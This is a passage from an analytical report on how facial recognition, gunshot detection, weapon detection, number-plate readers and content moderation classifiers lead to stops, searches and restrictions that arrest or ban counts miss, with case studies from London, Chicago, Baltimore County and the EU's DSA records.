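Garbett gives a similar figure for 2025, when police stopped 925 people without taking further action and arrested 1,130. She seems to have added up the same column, so her figure may count alerts instead of people and include some people officers never reached. She also asked the Mayor of London whether people could have a record of the stop, for instance to explain to an employer why they were late. The Mayor replied that the police do not have to make one when they stop and speak to someone.

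A count of arrests can hide these encounters even when the log includes them. The Met tested cameras mounted on street furniture in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that the force announced "one arrest every 35 minutes". The log has 12 deployments at North End, Croydon, between January and March, which appear to be the second half of the pilot. They lasted just under 51 hours and led to 89 arrests, or one every 34 minutes. They also produced 57 alerts with no action, or one every 53 minutes.

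### Alerts, people and arrests

Subtracting arrests from alerts, as in the first table, gives only a rough idea of how many people officers stopped and released. One person can set off two alerts by walking past the cameras twice, or be stopped at several deployments in a year. Some people who set off alerts get away before officers can stop them. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports on a deployment in January 2022 with 11 alerts, one of them false. Officers stopped seven people and arrested four. At a later deployment in the same place, there were four alerts and three arrests, and officers couldn't find the fourth person in the crowd.

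*LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists the reasons for the Met's 962 arrests. Of those arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 had breached conditions. These figures add up to 981, so some people were probably arrested for more than one reason.

Officers at a deployment also make arrests unrelated to the cameras, and Surrey Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a register of deployments, has a separate column for these. In Woking in November 2025 there were no alerts, but officers arrested one person and dealt with four others for theft. At Redhill the same month, all five alerts were correct. They led to two arrests, and officers processed a third person who had a court order. The register has no column for what happened to the other two.

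An arrest is also not the final outcome of a case. The Met has made more than 2,100 arrests with live facial recognition since the start of 2024, and more than 1,400 people have received a charge or a caution, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Someone arrested for missing a court date may already have a charge, and other cases were presumably still open, so the difference of roughly 700 is not a count of wrongful arrests.

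Counting stops is feasible. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Met's early trials for a 2019 report and recorded what happened after each alert. Officers stopped 22 people, 14 of whom had been misidentified. The technology has become much more accurate since then, but the Met's log still has no column for stops.

### When the match is right and the watchlist is wrong

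The College defines a true alert as one where the face in the street is the same as the face on the watchlist, whether or not the person should be on the watchlist. If a court has withdrawn a warrant and nobody has updated the database, the software can recognise the person correctly and officers can stop them for no good reason. The same would happen if someone had attached the wrong photograph to a suspect's record. Both would count as true alerts and leave the false alert rate unchanged.

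Fussey and Murray found that the Met had stopped people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. The Met now compiles each watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment, which limits the problem, but a new list drawn from an outdated record will contain the same errors.

In 2025 the BBC reported that two Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester had made Danielle Horan leave after Facewatch, a commercial facial recognition system, recognised her. The system identified her correctly, but its watchlist entry accused her of stealing toilet rolls she had paid for.

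An auditor can look for these errors by sampling stops that ended in no action and checking whether the watchlist entry was valid on the day of the stop. The auditor should also separate people listed for arrest from people listed so that police could check whether they were complying with their conditions, because a check that finds no breach may be what the police intended.

### Ten false alerts

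Officers did not stop four of the ten people with false alerts in the Met's annual report, and they spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met deserves credit for publishing these figures on what happened short of arrest. But its more prominent claim, that nobody was arrested after a false alert, would also have been true if officers had questioned all ten for an hour.

Eight of the ten people were Black. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the Met replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalances were not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 44% to 97%, so the imbalance would be significant if fewer than about 44% of the people scanned were Black.

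In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. The share was probably higher among people who passed the cameras, because the Met often deploys them in areas with fewer white residents than average, but 44% would be high for most of these areas. The Met's statement might hold if the comparison were with another group, such as the people on the watchlist. If many of them were Black, more Black passers-by would resemble someone on the list.

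That would make the algorithm less responsible for the unequal burden, but it would not make the burden more equal. National Physical Laboratory tests at a threshold of 0.6 found no significant difference in error rates by race, and the claimants in the High Court case did not dispute this. Such tests cannot show who gets stopped once the police have chosen the watchlist and where to use the system.

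Ten cases are also too few to show that false alerts affect all groups equally. It would be better to keep adding cases and to publish the ethnicity of everyone officers stop after an alert. With about a thousand no-action outcomes a year, that sample would be large enough to analyse.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

Shaun Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge station, and the system matched him to a photograph of his brother, which led police to him. The brother, who had been accused of seriously injuring Thompson, was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest for breaching bail.

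Officers stopped and detained Thompson. Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted he was the man on the watchlist but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to let them take his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a picture of his passport on his phone, and they let him go after checking his brother's records on the Police National Computer.

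Garbett says the stop lasted 30 minutes. The judges' account does not give a duration, and the Met's log has no column for one. Thompson told the court the stop left him angry and distressed, and that he was afraid it would happen again.

A count of arrests after false alerts would exclude him, and a count of false alerts would treat him the same as someone officers decided not to approach. His case also shows why the human check needs measuring separately. The check is meant to catch wrong matches, and the officers did suspect that this one was wrong, but they detained him anyway.

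The 30-minute stop took place under an earlier policy and a lower threshold, and the six stops in the annual report were much shorter, so an auditor should not assume that its length is typical. But to show that 30 minutes is not typical, the Met would have to record the length of every stop, including those after correct alerts.

### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Met over the policy in force when officers stopped him. The Met began reviewing that policy three weeks after the stop and introduced a new one in September 2024. The two sides then settled the original claim, with a payment to Thompson, and the claimants challenged the new policy.

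They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life, expression and assembly only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim, holding that the policy's limits on purposes, watchlists and locations, together with its system of authorisation, met this requirement.

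The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the use of the cameras was proportionate (whether its benefits justified the interference), and they did not claim that the Met had breached its equality duty. Because of the settlement, the court did not rule on whether Thompson's stop was lawful. The judges also stressed that they were not judging the merits of the technology.

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said afterwards that the judgment showed "fairness, accuracy and accountability were part of the design from the beginning". That overstates the judgment, because the court approved a policy that the Met had written after finding parts of the previous one unclear. An organisation that cites the ruling in an incident report can say that its policy is clear enough to be lawful, but not that a court has examined the burden of its stops.

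In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled on South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. It considered the effect negligible for a man whom the cameras had scanned but officers had not stopped, and added that the effect did not become weightier because many others were in the same position. Perset and Aranda, in contrast, allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. The two views are compatible because the court was weighing one man's rights and did not address people whom officers had stopped. But an auditor who applied the court's approach to stops as well would have no reason to count them.

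### Wrongful arrests in the United States

American police mostly use retrospective searches, and the best-known harm from these is wrongful arrest. No government body keeps a national count of such arrests, but journalists and civil liberties groups, particularly the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), have compiled lists from lawsuits and interviews. The Washington Post had found eight cases by January 2025.

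More cases have come to light since. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 and held him for more than two days, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Any count of these cases is a minimum and goes out of date quickly, so an auditor who quotes one should give its date and say who compiled it.

A typical case begins with a poor image from a security camera. The software returns a list of similar faces, an investigator chooses one, and a witness picks the same person from a set of photographs. The witness's choice is not independent evidence, because the software has already selected someone who looks like the culprit. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in this way in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours.

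To get onto one of these lists, a person has to be arrested, discover that facial recognition was involved and tell a lawyer or a reporter. The second step can be the hardest, because police often do not disclose that they used the software. Someone whom detectives question at home and then rule out will probably never learn why they came. Without an arrest, there is no court file and little reason for a journalist to investigate. For the same reasons, the lists omit people whom officers stop or search because of a match but do not arrest, so Thompson would be missing even if he had been stopped in Chicago.

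The lists of known wrongful arrests cannot support any error rate, high or low, because nobody knows how many searches police have run nationwide or how many innocent people they approached because of one. Defenders of the technology can point out that the known wrongful arrests are few compared with the many thousands of searches, but that would be reassuring only if the lists were complete. The lists do show that the human check can fail repeatedly in the same way.

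Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting anyone on the basis of a facial recognition result alone. It also requires an audit of cases since 2017 in which officers used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit should uncover wrongful arrests that the press missed, but it will not count people whom officers questioned without seeking a warrant.

### Rite Aid

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, treated lesser interventions as harm in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020 the company had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. After an alert, staff were to approach the customer or keep watch.

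The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around the store, searched them, told them to leave, accused them in front of friends or relatives and sometimes called the police. In one store they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, and her mother had to miss work because the child was so upset. The FTC listed all of these as injuries to consumers, whether or not the police arrested anyone.

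The complaint also alleged that Rite Aid had no working procedure for tracking how often matches were false or what staff did to people because of them. In one five-day period, the system generated more than 900 alerts for supposedly the same person, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Counting the alerts for each watchlist entry would have exposed the error.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had only tested the technology in a limited number of stores. It settled without a trial, so no court ruled on whether the injuries broke the law. The settlement banned the company for five years from using facial recognition for security. If it used another biometric security system, it would generally have to tell customers when it added them to a database and when it took action against them because of a match. London police have no such duty to the people they stop and release.

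## Police responses to gunshot, weapon and number-plate alerts

A facial recognition alert points to one person, and if officers stop that person, the alert is probably the reason. Gunshot, weapon and number-plate alerts point to the location of a possible gunshot, an object in a camera image or a passing car. Officers who respond may stop several people or nobody, depending partly on the alert and partly on what they see when they arrive. An auditor counting these stops first has to decide which ones the alert caused.

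### Matching alerts to stops in Chicago

Chicago used ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, in 12 police districts until 2024. When its sensors picked up a bang, software flagged the sound as possible gunfire and estimated where it came from. A company employee listened to the recording and decided whether to alert the police. Police analysts passed the alert to the city's emergency communications office, which gave it a ten-digit event number and sent officers.

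*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 gunshot alerts that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021. It used event numbers to link alerts to investigatory stops, which are short detentions based on reasonable suspicion. Department rules required officers to copy the relevant event number onto the report they completed for each person they stopped. Of the 50,176 alerts, 1,056 (2.1%) shared a number with at least one stop report. These reports covered 1,740 people, and officers stopped as many as seven after a single alert.

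In about 80% of the matches, officers had written only the last five digits of the number, so the inspector general's staff had to reconstruct the rest. Without that step, they would have linked only about 213 alerts, or 0.4%, to a stop.

| What officers recorded after the alert | Alerts | Share of matched alerts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stop | 1,056 | 100% |
| At least one pat-down | 825 | 78.1% |
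| At least one search | 342 | 32.4% |
| At least one arrest | 244 | 23.1% |
| At least one gun recovered | 152 | 14.4% |

A count of arrests would leave out the other 812 alerts, and so at least 812 people whom officers stopped but did not arrest. The city's outcome codes could also hide these stops. Officers reported a code when they finished at the scene, and they reported "other police service" for 29,480 alerts. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found 407 stops under alerts closed with this code, although the code does not indicate that officers detained anybody.

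### What the missing outcome codes do to the percentages

The database had no outcome code for 8,346 alerts (16.6%). Of the 41,830 alerts with a code, 4,556 had a code for a crime that probably involved a gun, which is 10.9% of the alerts with a code and 9.1% of all alerts.

The share is 9.1% if all the cases with missing codes are counted as having no evidence of a gun crime, 10.9% if they are assumed to be like the other cases, and 25.7% if they were all gun crimes. An auditor who can't recover the codes should publish the whole range.

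Dispatchers had tagged 8,379 ShotSpotter records as duplicates, and the inspector general's staff kept them in the data because some matched stop reports. That total is close to the number of missing codes, so the two groups may largely overlap, although the study does not draw this connection. If they do, most records without a code are second alerts for incidents that already had one, and 10.9% is the better figure.

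The two percentages are easy to mix up. WTTW News' *ShotSpotter Alerts 'Rarely' Lead to Evidence of Gun Crime* (2021) gave 9.1% as the share of alerts with a recorded outcome, probably because 41,830 and 9.1% appear in the same sentence of the study's summary.

### Stops that matched no alert

The inspector general's staff also searched the written part of the stop reports for "spotter" and "SST". They found 1,366 more reports whose event number matched none of the 50,176 alerts. Each report covers one person, so the comparable figure is the 1,740 people in the matched reports, not the 1,056 alerts.

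Staff then read a random sample of 72 of these reports, one for each district in each quarter. In 13 of them, the officer had identified a particular alert by its correct number but filed the stop under a different number. In ten, the officer was not responding to a particular alert but cited how often alerts occurred in the area. The study does not categorize the other 49. Applying these shares to all 1,366 reports roughly estimates how many stops each kind of link to an alert would add.

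| Link between the stop and ShotSpotter | Stop reports |
|---|---|
| Same event number as an alert | 1,740 |
| Alert number only in the officer's narrative | about 250 |
| Frequency of alerts in the area | about 190 |
| Some other mention of ShotSpotter | about 930 |
| No mention, or no report written | unknown |

The estimated stop rate depends heavily on the rule for attributing stops to alerts. Counting only stops that share an event number with an alert gives 3.5 people stopped per 100 alerts. Adding stops whose reports give the alert number in the narrative raises the rate to about 4.0, and adding every stop whose report mentions ShotSpotter raises it to 6.2. These estimates are imprecise because the sample is small and gives quiet districts the same weight as busy ones.

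Stops based on the frequency of alerts are the hardest to assign. In one, officers patrolling an area with many alerts approached a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb. They saw the passenger adjust his trousers and bend forward, and later patted him down. They found no weapon and let him go with a verbal warning. Only one of the ten such stops in the sample led to an arrest.

Under US law, being in a high-crime area is not enough to justify a stop, but officers may take the location into account. An alert that produced no evidence when officers responded can therefore help justify a stop there weeks later. Attributing that stop to the most recent alert would be arbitrary, and leaving it out would miss one of the system's effects. It would be better to count stops that cite the area's past alerts as a separate category.

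### Whether the stop would have happened anyway

A shared event number shows that officers recorded a stop as part of their response to an alert, but it does not prove that they would otherwise have left the person alone. In one matched case, officers on their way to an alert saw a car turn at high speed. They stopped it, knowing that the system had just detected shots nearby, and found a loaded pistol under the driver's seat. They might have stopped the car for speeding even without the alert.

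A resident could also have phoned 911 about the same shots. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a 2020 study of St. Louis, where calls reporting shots fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter, while police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80%. If all the earlier responses came from calls, then for every 100 responses before installation there were 180 afterwards, 70 from calls and 110 from sensors. Thirty of the 110 sensor responses replaced calls that residents no longer made, and the other 80 were additional. By this estimate, police would have gone to roughly a quarter of the sensor-reported incidents anyway.

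The same discount may not apply to stops, since officers might behave differently when a caller has described a suspect. Chicago could estimate the effect more directly by comparing the number of stops in the 12 districts before and after it switched the system off, with the city's other districts as a control. For a yearly report, the recorded link is more practical, as long as the organisation doesn't present it as proof of cause.

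### The company's reply and Chicago's decisions since

SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, argues in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that an alert is itself evidence of gunfire because it comes with a recording, a time and a place. Officers may find nothing because they arrived late, the shooter picked up the casings or the witnesses left. The company puts its rate of false alerts at 0.5%. It also calculates that ShotSpotter alerted Chicago police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 callers did during the study period.

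The company is right that 9.1% is not an accuracy rate. The city's deputy inspector general agreed, telling GovTech that the absence of a gun-crime outcome does not necessarily mean that nobody fired a shot. But the 0.5% figure is weak evidence too, because it relies on police departments to report mistakes, and officers who find an empty street usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong.

The figure for victims is a stronger argument for the system. If it is correct, the system led police to about one unreported victim for every two people they recorded stopping, and many residents might accept that tradeoff. The St. Louis study raises one doubt, since some people may not have called 911 because they expected the sensors to alert police. Finding victims also does not show that officers stopped the right people. Even if every alert came from a real gunshot, it would identify only a location,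 and most people nearby would have had nothing to do with the shooting.

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's use of ShotSpotter in 2024. According to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026), homicides fell in 2025 by about 29% across the city and by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that once had sensors. This suggests that removing the system did not cause a surge in killings, but many other things affect homicides, so the decline doesn't show whether the system saved lives.

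Chicago may soon have a replacement for ShotSpotter. In October 2026, officials announced tests of a new system in six districts while they considered bids from nine firms, including SoundThinking. *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* (CBS News) reports that voters overwhelmingly supported bringing the technology back in a November referendum. The city has since changed its plan for the tests. On 18 November, the council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). The officer's stated aims for the tests include checking vendors' claims and civil liberties safeguards. She could also require every stop report to include the alert's full number, which would be much easier to arrange before the contract is awarded.

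### A cancelled alert at a Baltimore County school

Some schools use software that searches security camera images for guns. Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced a system from Omnilert in 2023 and had it in all its schools by spring 2024. On 20 October 2025 the system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos and was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice.

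Omnilert's staff looked at the image first and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
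| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told The Banner, a local news outlet, that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. Early coverage focused on him, although Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, noted within days that police had detained other students at gunpoint. In November 2026, four teenagers sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by their lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, alleges that officers made all four kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. A single alert may therefore have led police to stop four teenagers.

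The principal had not noticed the cancellation. According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that she had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, and that doing this on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation text. She saw the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The alert had gone to 15 people, 10 of them in the police department, and one police employee had already helped to cancel it when the department's officers set off.

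Omnilert and the school district both said the technology had worked as intended. For Omnilert, that meant detecting a possible gun and passing the image to people who could assess it. A spokesman told The Banner that the incident was resolved "within moments". By that standard, the case ended with the 7:06 cancellation, 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The company also said the object still looked like a gun to most people, while Allen, who had seen the image, said it looked like a bag of chips.

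The inspector general's statistics have a similar limit. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. If both rates apply to the same flags, the software flagged at least 2,500 objects for each one that required notifying the police.

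The lawsuit uses the second rate to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. That is an overstatement, because some of the alerts involved replica guns or objects worth a closer look. The rate also cannot measure harm to students, because it counts alerts that required police, and the Kenwood alert did not require them. An auditor would have to link that alert to the police dispatch to find the stops, since the alert's final status alone would suggest a cancellation with no further action, and the dispatch alone would show a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

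The inspector general also concluded that the software showed no bias, since it detects objects and does not use race or gender. Leaving race out of the inputs does not rule out unequal results, as with nationality in the DWP's advances model. The finding also doesn't cover the human decisions that followed the alert. Allen's grandfather questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

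The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Nearby Charles County already sends alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Banner that his district had had no false positives, but he also described contacting parents when the system flagged a child with a toy weapon, so he evidently counts a toy weapon as a correct detection. Contacting the parents is still an intervention, although far milder than an armed search.

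A stricter filter could miss more guns. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert because its system allegedly failed to detect the gun. A district can record what happens after each alert without having to choose between missed guns and needless searches. It can then see how many searches it is accepting in exchange for the chance of an early warning.

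### A misread number plate in San Francisco

Automatic number-plate readers photograph passing cars, convert the plates to text and compare them with lists of stolen or wanted vehicles. Harm should be easier to attribute to these alerts, because the alert identifies the vehicle that officers stop.

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, a 2014 ruling by a federal appeals court, describes a police stop that followed a false number-plate alert. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a police car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen truck. A sergeant stopped her without visually confirming the plate. Officers held her at gunpoint, handcuffed her, made her kneel, and kept her for up to 20 minutes before they discovered the mistake. The court held that a jury should decide whether the stop was reasonable.

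The readers have improved since 2009, but the case shows a problem with the data that does not depend on their accuracy. Suppose an auditor links alerts to stops by number plate. The records will match when the reader was right, because both contain the same plate. After a misread, the alert will contain the wrong plate and the stop report will probably contain the real one, so the records will not match. The auditor would then miss the cases in which police stopped the wrong driver, and could conclude that no misread had ever led to a stop.

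A number plate also identifies a car, not the people in it. If officers order a driver and three passengers out at gunpoint, a count of vehicles will show one stop. Each person needs a record, as in Chicago, where officers complete a separate report for everyone they detain.

### What a dispatch record must contain

To keep stops linked to the alerts that led to them, the system should give each alert a unique number when issuing it. Software should then copy the full number into the dispatch record and every stop report that follows, because officers in a hurry will shorten it or leave it out. If a stop gets its own event number, the report needs a separate field for the alert's number. These steps would have linked the 13 stops in the Chicago sample that officers filed under a different number, and they would also work when a plate reader misreads a plate.

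The dispatch record should show the alert's current status, and who made each change and when. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. At Kenwood, a dispatcher who could see the 7:06 cancellation would have had good reason to question the report that came in after 7:17.

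That report reached the precinct by phone, however, and a phone call doesn't include an alert number. Whoever answers has to ask whether the caller saw the weapon in person or in an alert and, if it was in an alert, look up the number. Otherwise the record will describe an ordinary witness report, and officers will respond to it as one.

The stop report should also give the reason for the stop. The options should include a specific alert, the history of alerts in the area, a 911 call and something the officer saw. Officers should be able to choose more than one. Those who stopped the speeding car could have recorded both the alert and the driving. The auditor would still not know whether they would have stopped the car for the driving alone, but she could count such stops separately from those based only on an alert.

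Officers may have a reason to leave the alert out of their stop reports if many fruitless stops would make the system look bad. An auditor can check for this by taking a random sample of alerts and looking for nearby stops in the next half hour whose reports don't mention an alert. Some of these stops will be coincidences, but body-camera footage and radio recordings should show which officers were responding to the alert.

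## Content moderation short of removal or a ban

Large platforms run classifiers, programs that sort posts and accounts into categories such as spam, nudity or hate speech. A classifier's flag can lead to a deleted post or a banned account, but it can also lead to milder restrictions that are harder to see and count, such as pushing a user's posts down the feed. Unlike a driver whom police stop after a misread number plate, the user may never find out that anything has happened.

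### From a flag to a restriction

The table lists the main restrictions and who typically imposes them, although platforms differ. The last column gives each restriction's name in the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *API and Schema*.

| Restriction | Effect on the user | Who typically acts | Name in the EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
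| Reduced visibility | Fewer people see the post | Software alone | Demotion |
| Age gate | Only adults can open the post | Software alone or a moderator | Age restriction |
| Warning label | A notice covers or accompanies the post | Software, often copying a person's earlier judgement | Labelling |
| Lost advertising income | The post or channel earns nothing | Software first, a person on request | Suspension or termination of payments |
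| Hold for review | Nobody sees the post until someone checks it | Software holds it, a moderator releases it | None of its own |
| Feature limit | The user can't comment, stream or advertise for a while | Software, based on earlier violations | Partial suspension of the service |
| Account lock | The user can't get in | Software alone, with review on appeal | Account suspension |
| Demand for identity documents | The user must prove their age or identity | Software asks, software or a person checks | None of its own |

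A platform that holds a post or asks for a passport would have to record the action as an "other" restriction or as a suspension. An analyst could then find it only by reading the free text.

The database has one field for whether software detected the item and another for whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. A figure described only as "automated moderation" could refer to either, and the difference matters to a user who wants to know whether a person looked at her post before the platform restricted it.

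A wrong flag that has no immediate effect may still bring a user closer to losing her account. Facebook restricts users more as they collect strikes, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and Meta's policy suggests that losing an account generally takes at least five. Severe violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation material, are an exception, so a user wrongly flagged for one can lose the account without facing milder restrictions first.

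### The argument for quiet measures

Demotion is usually much milder than a ban. The post stays up, the author keeps her account and contacts, and the platform can easily undo the demotion. If platforms could only delete or do nothing, they would probably delete some posts that they now demote.

Platforms also have a good reason not to announce every restriction. A spammer who learns which message set off the filter can reword it and try again. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain their restrictions to the users affected, but the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content". A florist whose posts a classifier mistakes for spam should still get an explanation, but a platform that trusts its classifier will not send her one.

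As with the DWP's fraud model, a platform's need to protect its method doesn't justify hiding totals, such as how many accounts a filter demoted last month and how many of those a later check cleared. Individually mild restrictions can also do more harm than they appear to, because a shop whose every post is demoted for six months could lose more business than one banned for a weekend.

### What appeals can show

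Platforms commonly publish how many items they acted on, how many appeals they received and how many items they restored. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in the DSA's first two years. The platforms overturned around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

That is a lot of corrected mistakes, but the 30% is not an error rate. Suppose a platform's software demotes 8,000 posts in one month without human involvement, and moderators approve the removal of another 2,000 that the software flagged. The platform tells users about removals but not demotions.

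| Invented month | Demoted by software alone | Removed after a moderator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Posts restricted | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Restricted wrongly | 800 | 100 |
| Appeals about wrongly restricted posts | 40 | 80 |
| Appeals about rightly restricted posts | 40 | 320 |
| Wrongly restricted posts restored | 30 | 60 |
| Restorations per appeal | 37.5% | 15% |
| Restorations per restriction | 0.4% | 3% |
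| True error rate | 10% | 5% |

Restorations per appeal overstate the error rate in both columns, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Restorations per restriction understate it, because most people with a good case never appeal or lose when they do. The second rate also puts the columns in the wrong order, making demotions seem to go wrong far less often than removals, although the software working alone makes twice as many mistakes per post.

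Suppose the platform now starts telling users about demotions, without changing the classifier, and appeals rise from 80 to 1,600. If 480 of these concern wrongly demoted posts and the platform again restores three-quarters of those posts, restorations rise from 30 to 360. A newspaper could report this as a twelvefold increase in mistakes. The restoration rate per appeal would fall from 37.5% to 22.5%, which the platform could present as an improvement.

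A restored post may also have lost its audience. Suppose a post would normally get 1,000 views, 950 of them in the first five days. The platform demotes it from the start, which cuts its views by 80%, and lifts the restriction at the end of day five. The post gets 190 views while demoted and 50 afterwards. It has permanently lost 760 views, yet the platform counts the error as corrected. If the post was about a demonstration that weekend, the last 50 views may also come too late to be useful.

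To estimate the error rate, the platform could give moderators a random 200 of the 8,000 demoted posts without telling them what the software decided. They would find about 20 mistakes, which gives an error rate of about 10%, plus or minus roughly four percentage points. This works even if no user has appealed, and it doesn't alert spammers.

### What the Digital Services Act records

The DSA has produced the fullest public record of lesser restrictions. Under Article 17, a platform must send the user a statement of reasons that describes the restriction, the facts behind it and its legal or contractual ground. The platform must also send a copy without personal data to the Commission's Transparency Database.

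Each database entry assigns the content to a category, such as scams, self-harm, protection of minors or "other violation" of the platform's terms. It also records whether the platform acted on its own initiative or after a notice, for example from a trusted flagger (an organisation with official expert status). Platforms must file a statement for a demotion as well as for a ban, so the restriction is counted even if nobody complains.

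*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reports that the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November. Few of these concern what people say online. According to *EU DSA*, a website that re-aggregates the data, a few marketplaces dominate the volumes, and Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. Each entry records a decision and contains no personal data, so nobody can tell whether a thousand demotions affected a thousand people or one.

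Individual entries vary in quality. Brandes graded 25 statements from 25 platforms with a language model, then checked the grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts, and another described a terminated account as suspended, which confuses a permanent outcome with a temporary measure. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are.

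None of the 25 statements included instructions for challenging the decision. This omission is deliberate, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that redress options matter only to the recipient of the statement. An auditor should also download the data promptly, because the Commission removes statements from the search tool after six months and withdraws the daily files after 18 months.

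### Planned and actual duration

The database records a start date and, for each kind of restriction, an end date. Platforms leave the end date blank if the restriction is indefinite. They supply these dates when they submit the statement, and the schema has no field for a later reversal.

The database records how long the platform intended the restriction to last. If the platform locks an account on 1 March with no end date and restores it on 29 March after an appeal, the entry will still describe an indefinite suspension. An analyst can't distinguish that user from one who never got back in. The dates for a fixed seven-day limit on commenting will be right unless the platform lifts the limit early.

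Platforms must also publish regular transparency reports, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template for them. Under this template, platforms must report the median number of hours from a user's complaint to the decision on it. If someone is locked out for three weeks before finding the complaint form and gets an answer two days later, the case counts as 48 hours. Neither source gives the total time users spend under restriction.

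### The new harmonised reports

The very largest platforms had to use the template for the second half of 2025, and the European Commission says the first harmonised reports appeared in February 2026. Other platforms have 2026 as their first full reporting year, so their reports are due by the end of February 2027.

The template has separate columns for demotion, age restriction, labelling, lost payments and account suspension. A platform that could have suspended payments but didn't must enter 0, while one that makes no payments leaves the cell empty. A platform that corrects an old report must mark the new version, explain the change and keep the earlier version public. Such a rule would have made HMRC's successive counts of wrongly suspended families much easier to follow.

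The template is less clear about human involvement. The heading of one column refers to measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but the instructions for that column describe measures taken solely by automated means, which could exclude every post that software found and a moderator then removed. Another section covers measures taken solely by automated means and those taken without them, but has no row for decisions that involved both software and a moderator. The section on complaints doesn't separate decisions made by software alone from those made by moderators, so readers can't tell from the reports whether the software's decisions are overturned more often.

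The most useful new figures may be for precision, the share of automated measures that were correct. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects them for eight platforms. Facebook reported 96% and YouTube 86% for user content. At those rates, a million automated measures would include about 40,000 mistakes on Facebook and 137,000 on YouTube. If a platform measured precision on a random sample, its figure is much closer to a real error rate than anything based on appeals. If it assumed that every uncontested decision was right, its figure misses uncontested mistakes, just as appeals data do. The template's wording also focuses on automatically removed content, so the figures may not cover demotions.

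Facebook reported 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, even though its systems caught only 52% of violating content. Accuracy counts every harmless post the systems left alone as a success. Dividing false facial recognition alerts by everyone who walks past the camera creates the same problem.

### Two records that disagree

Trujillo and colleagues also compared the reports with the 630 million database entries from the same eight platforms and six months. The table covers measures that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms, and combines decisions by people and by software.

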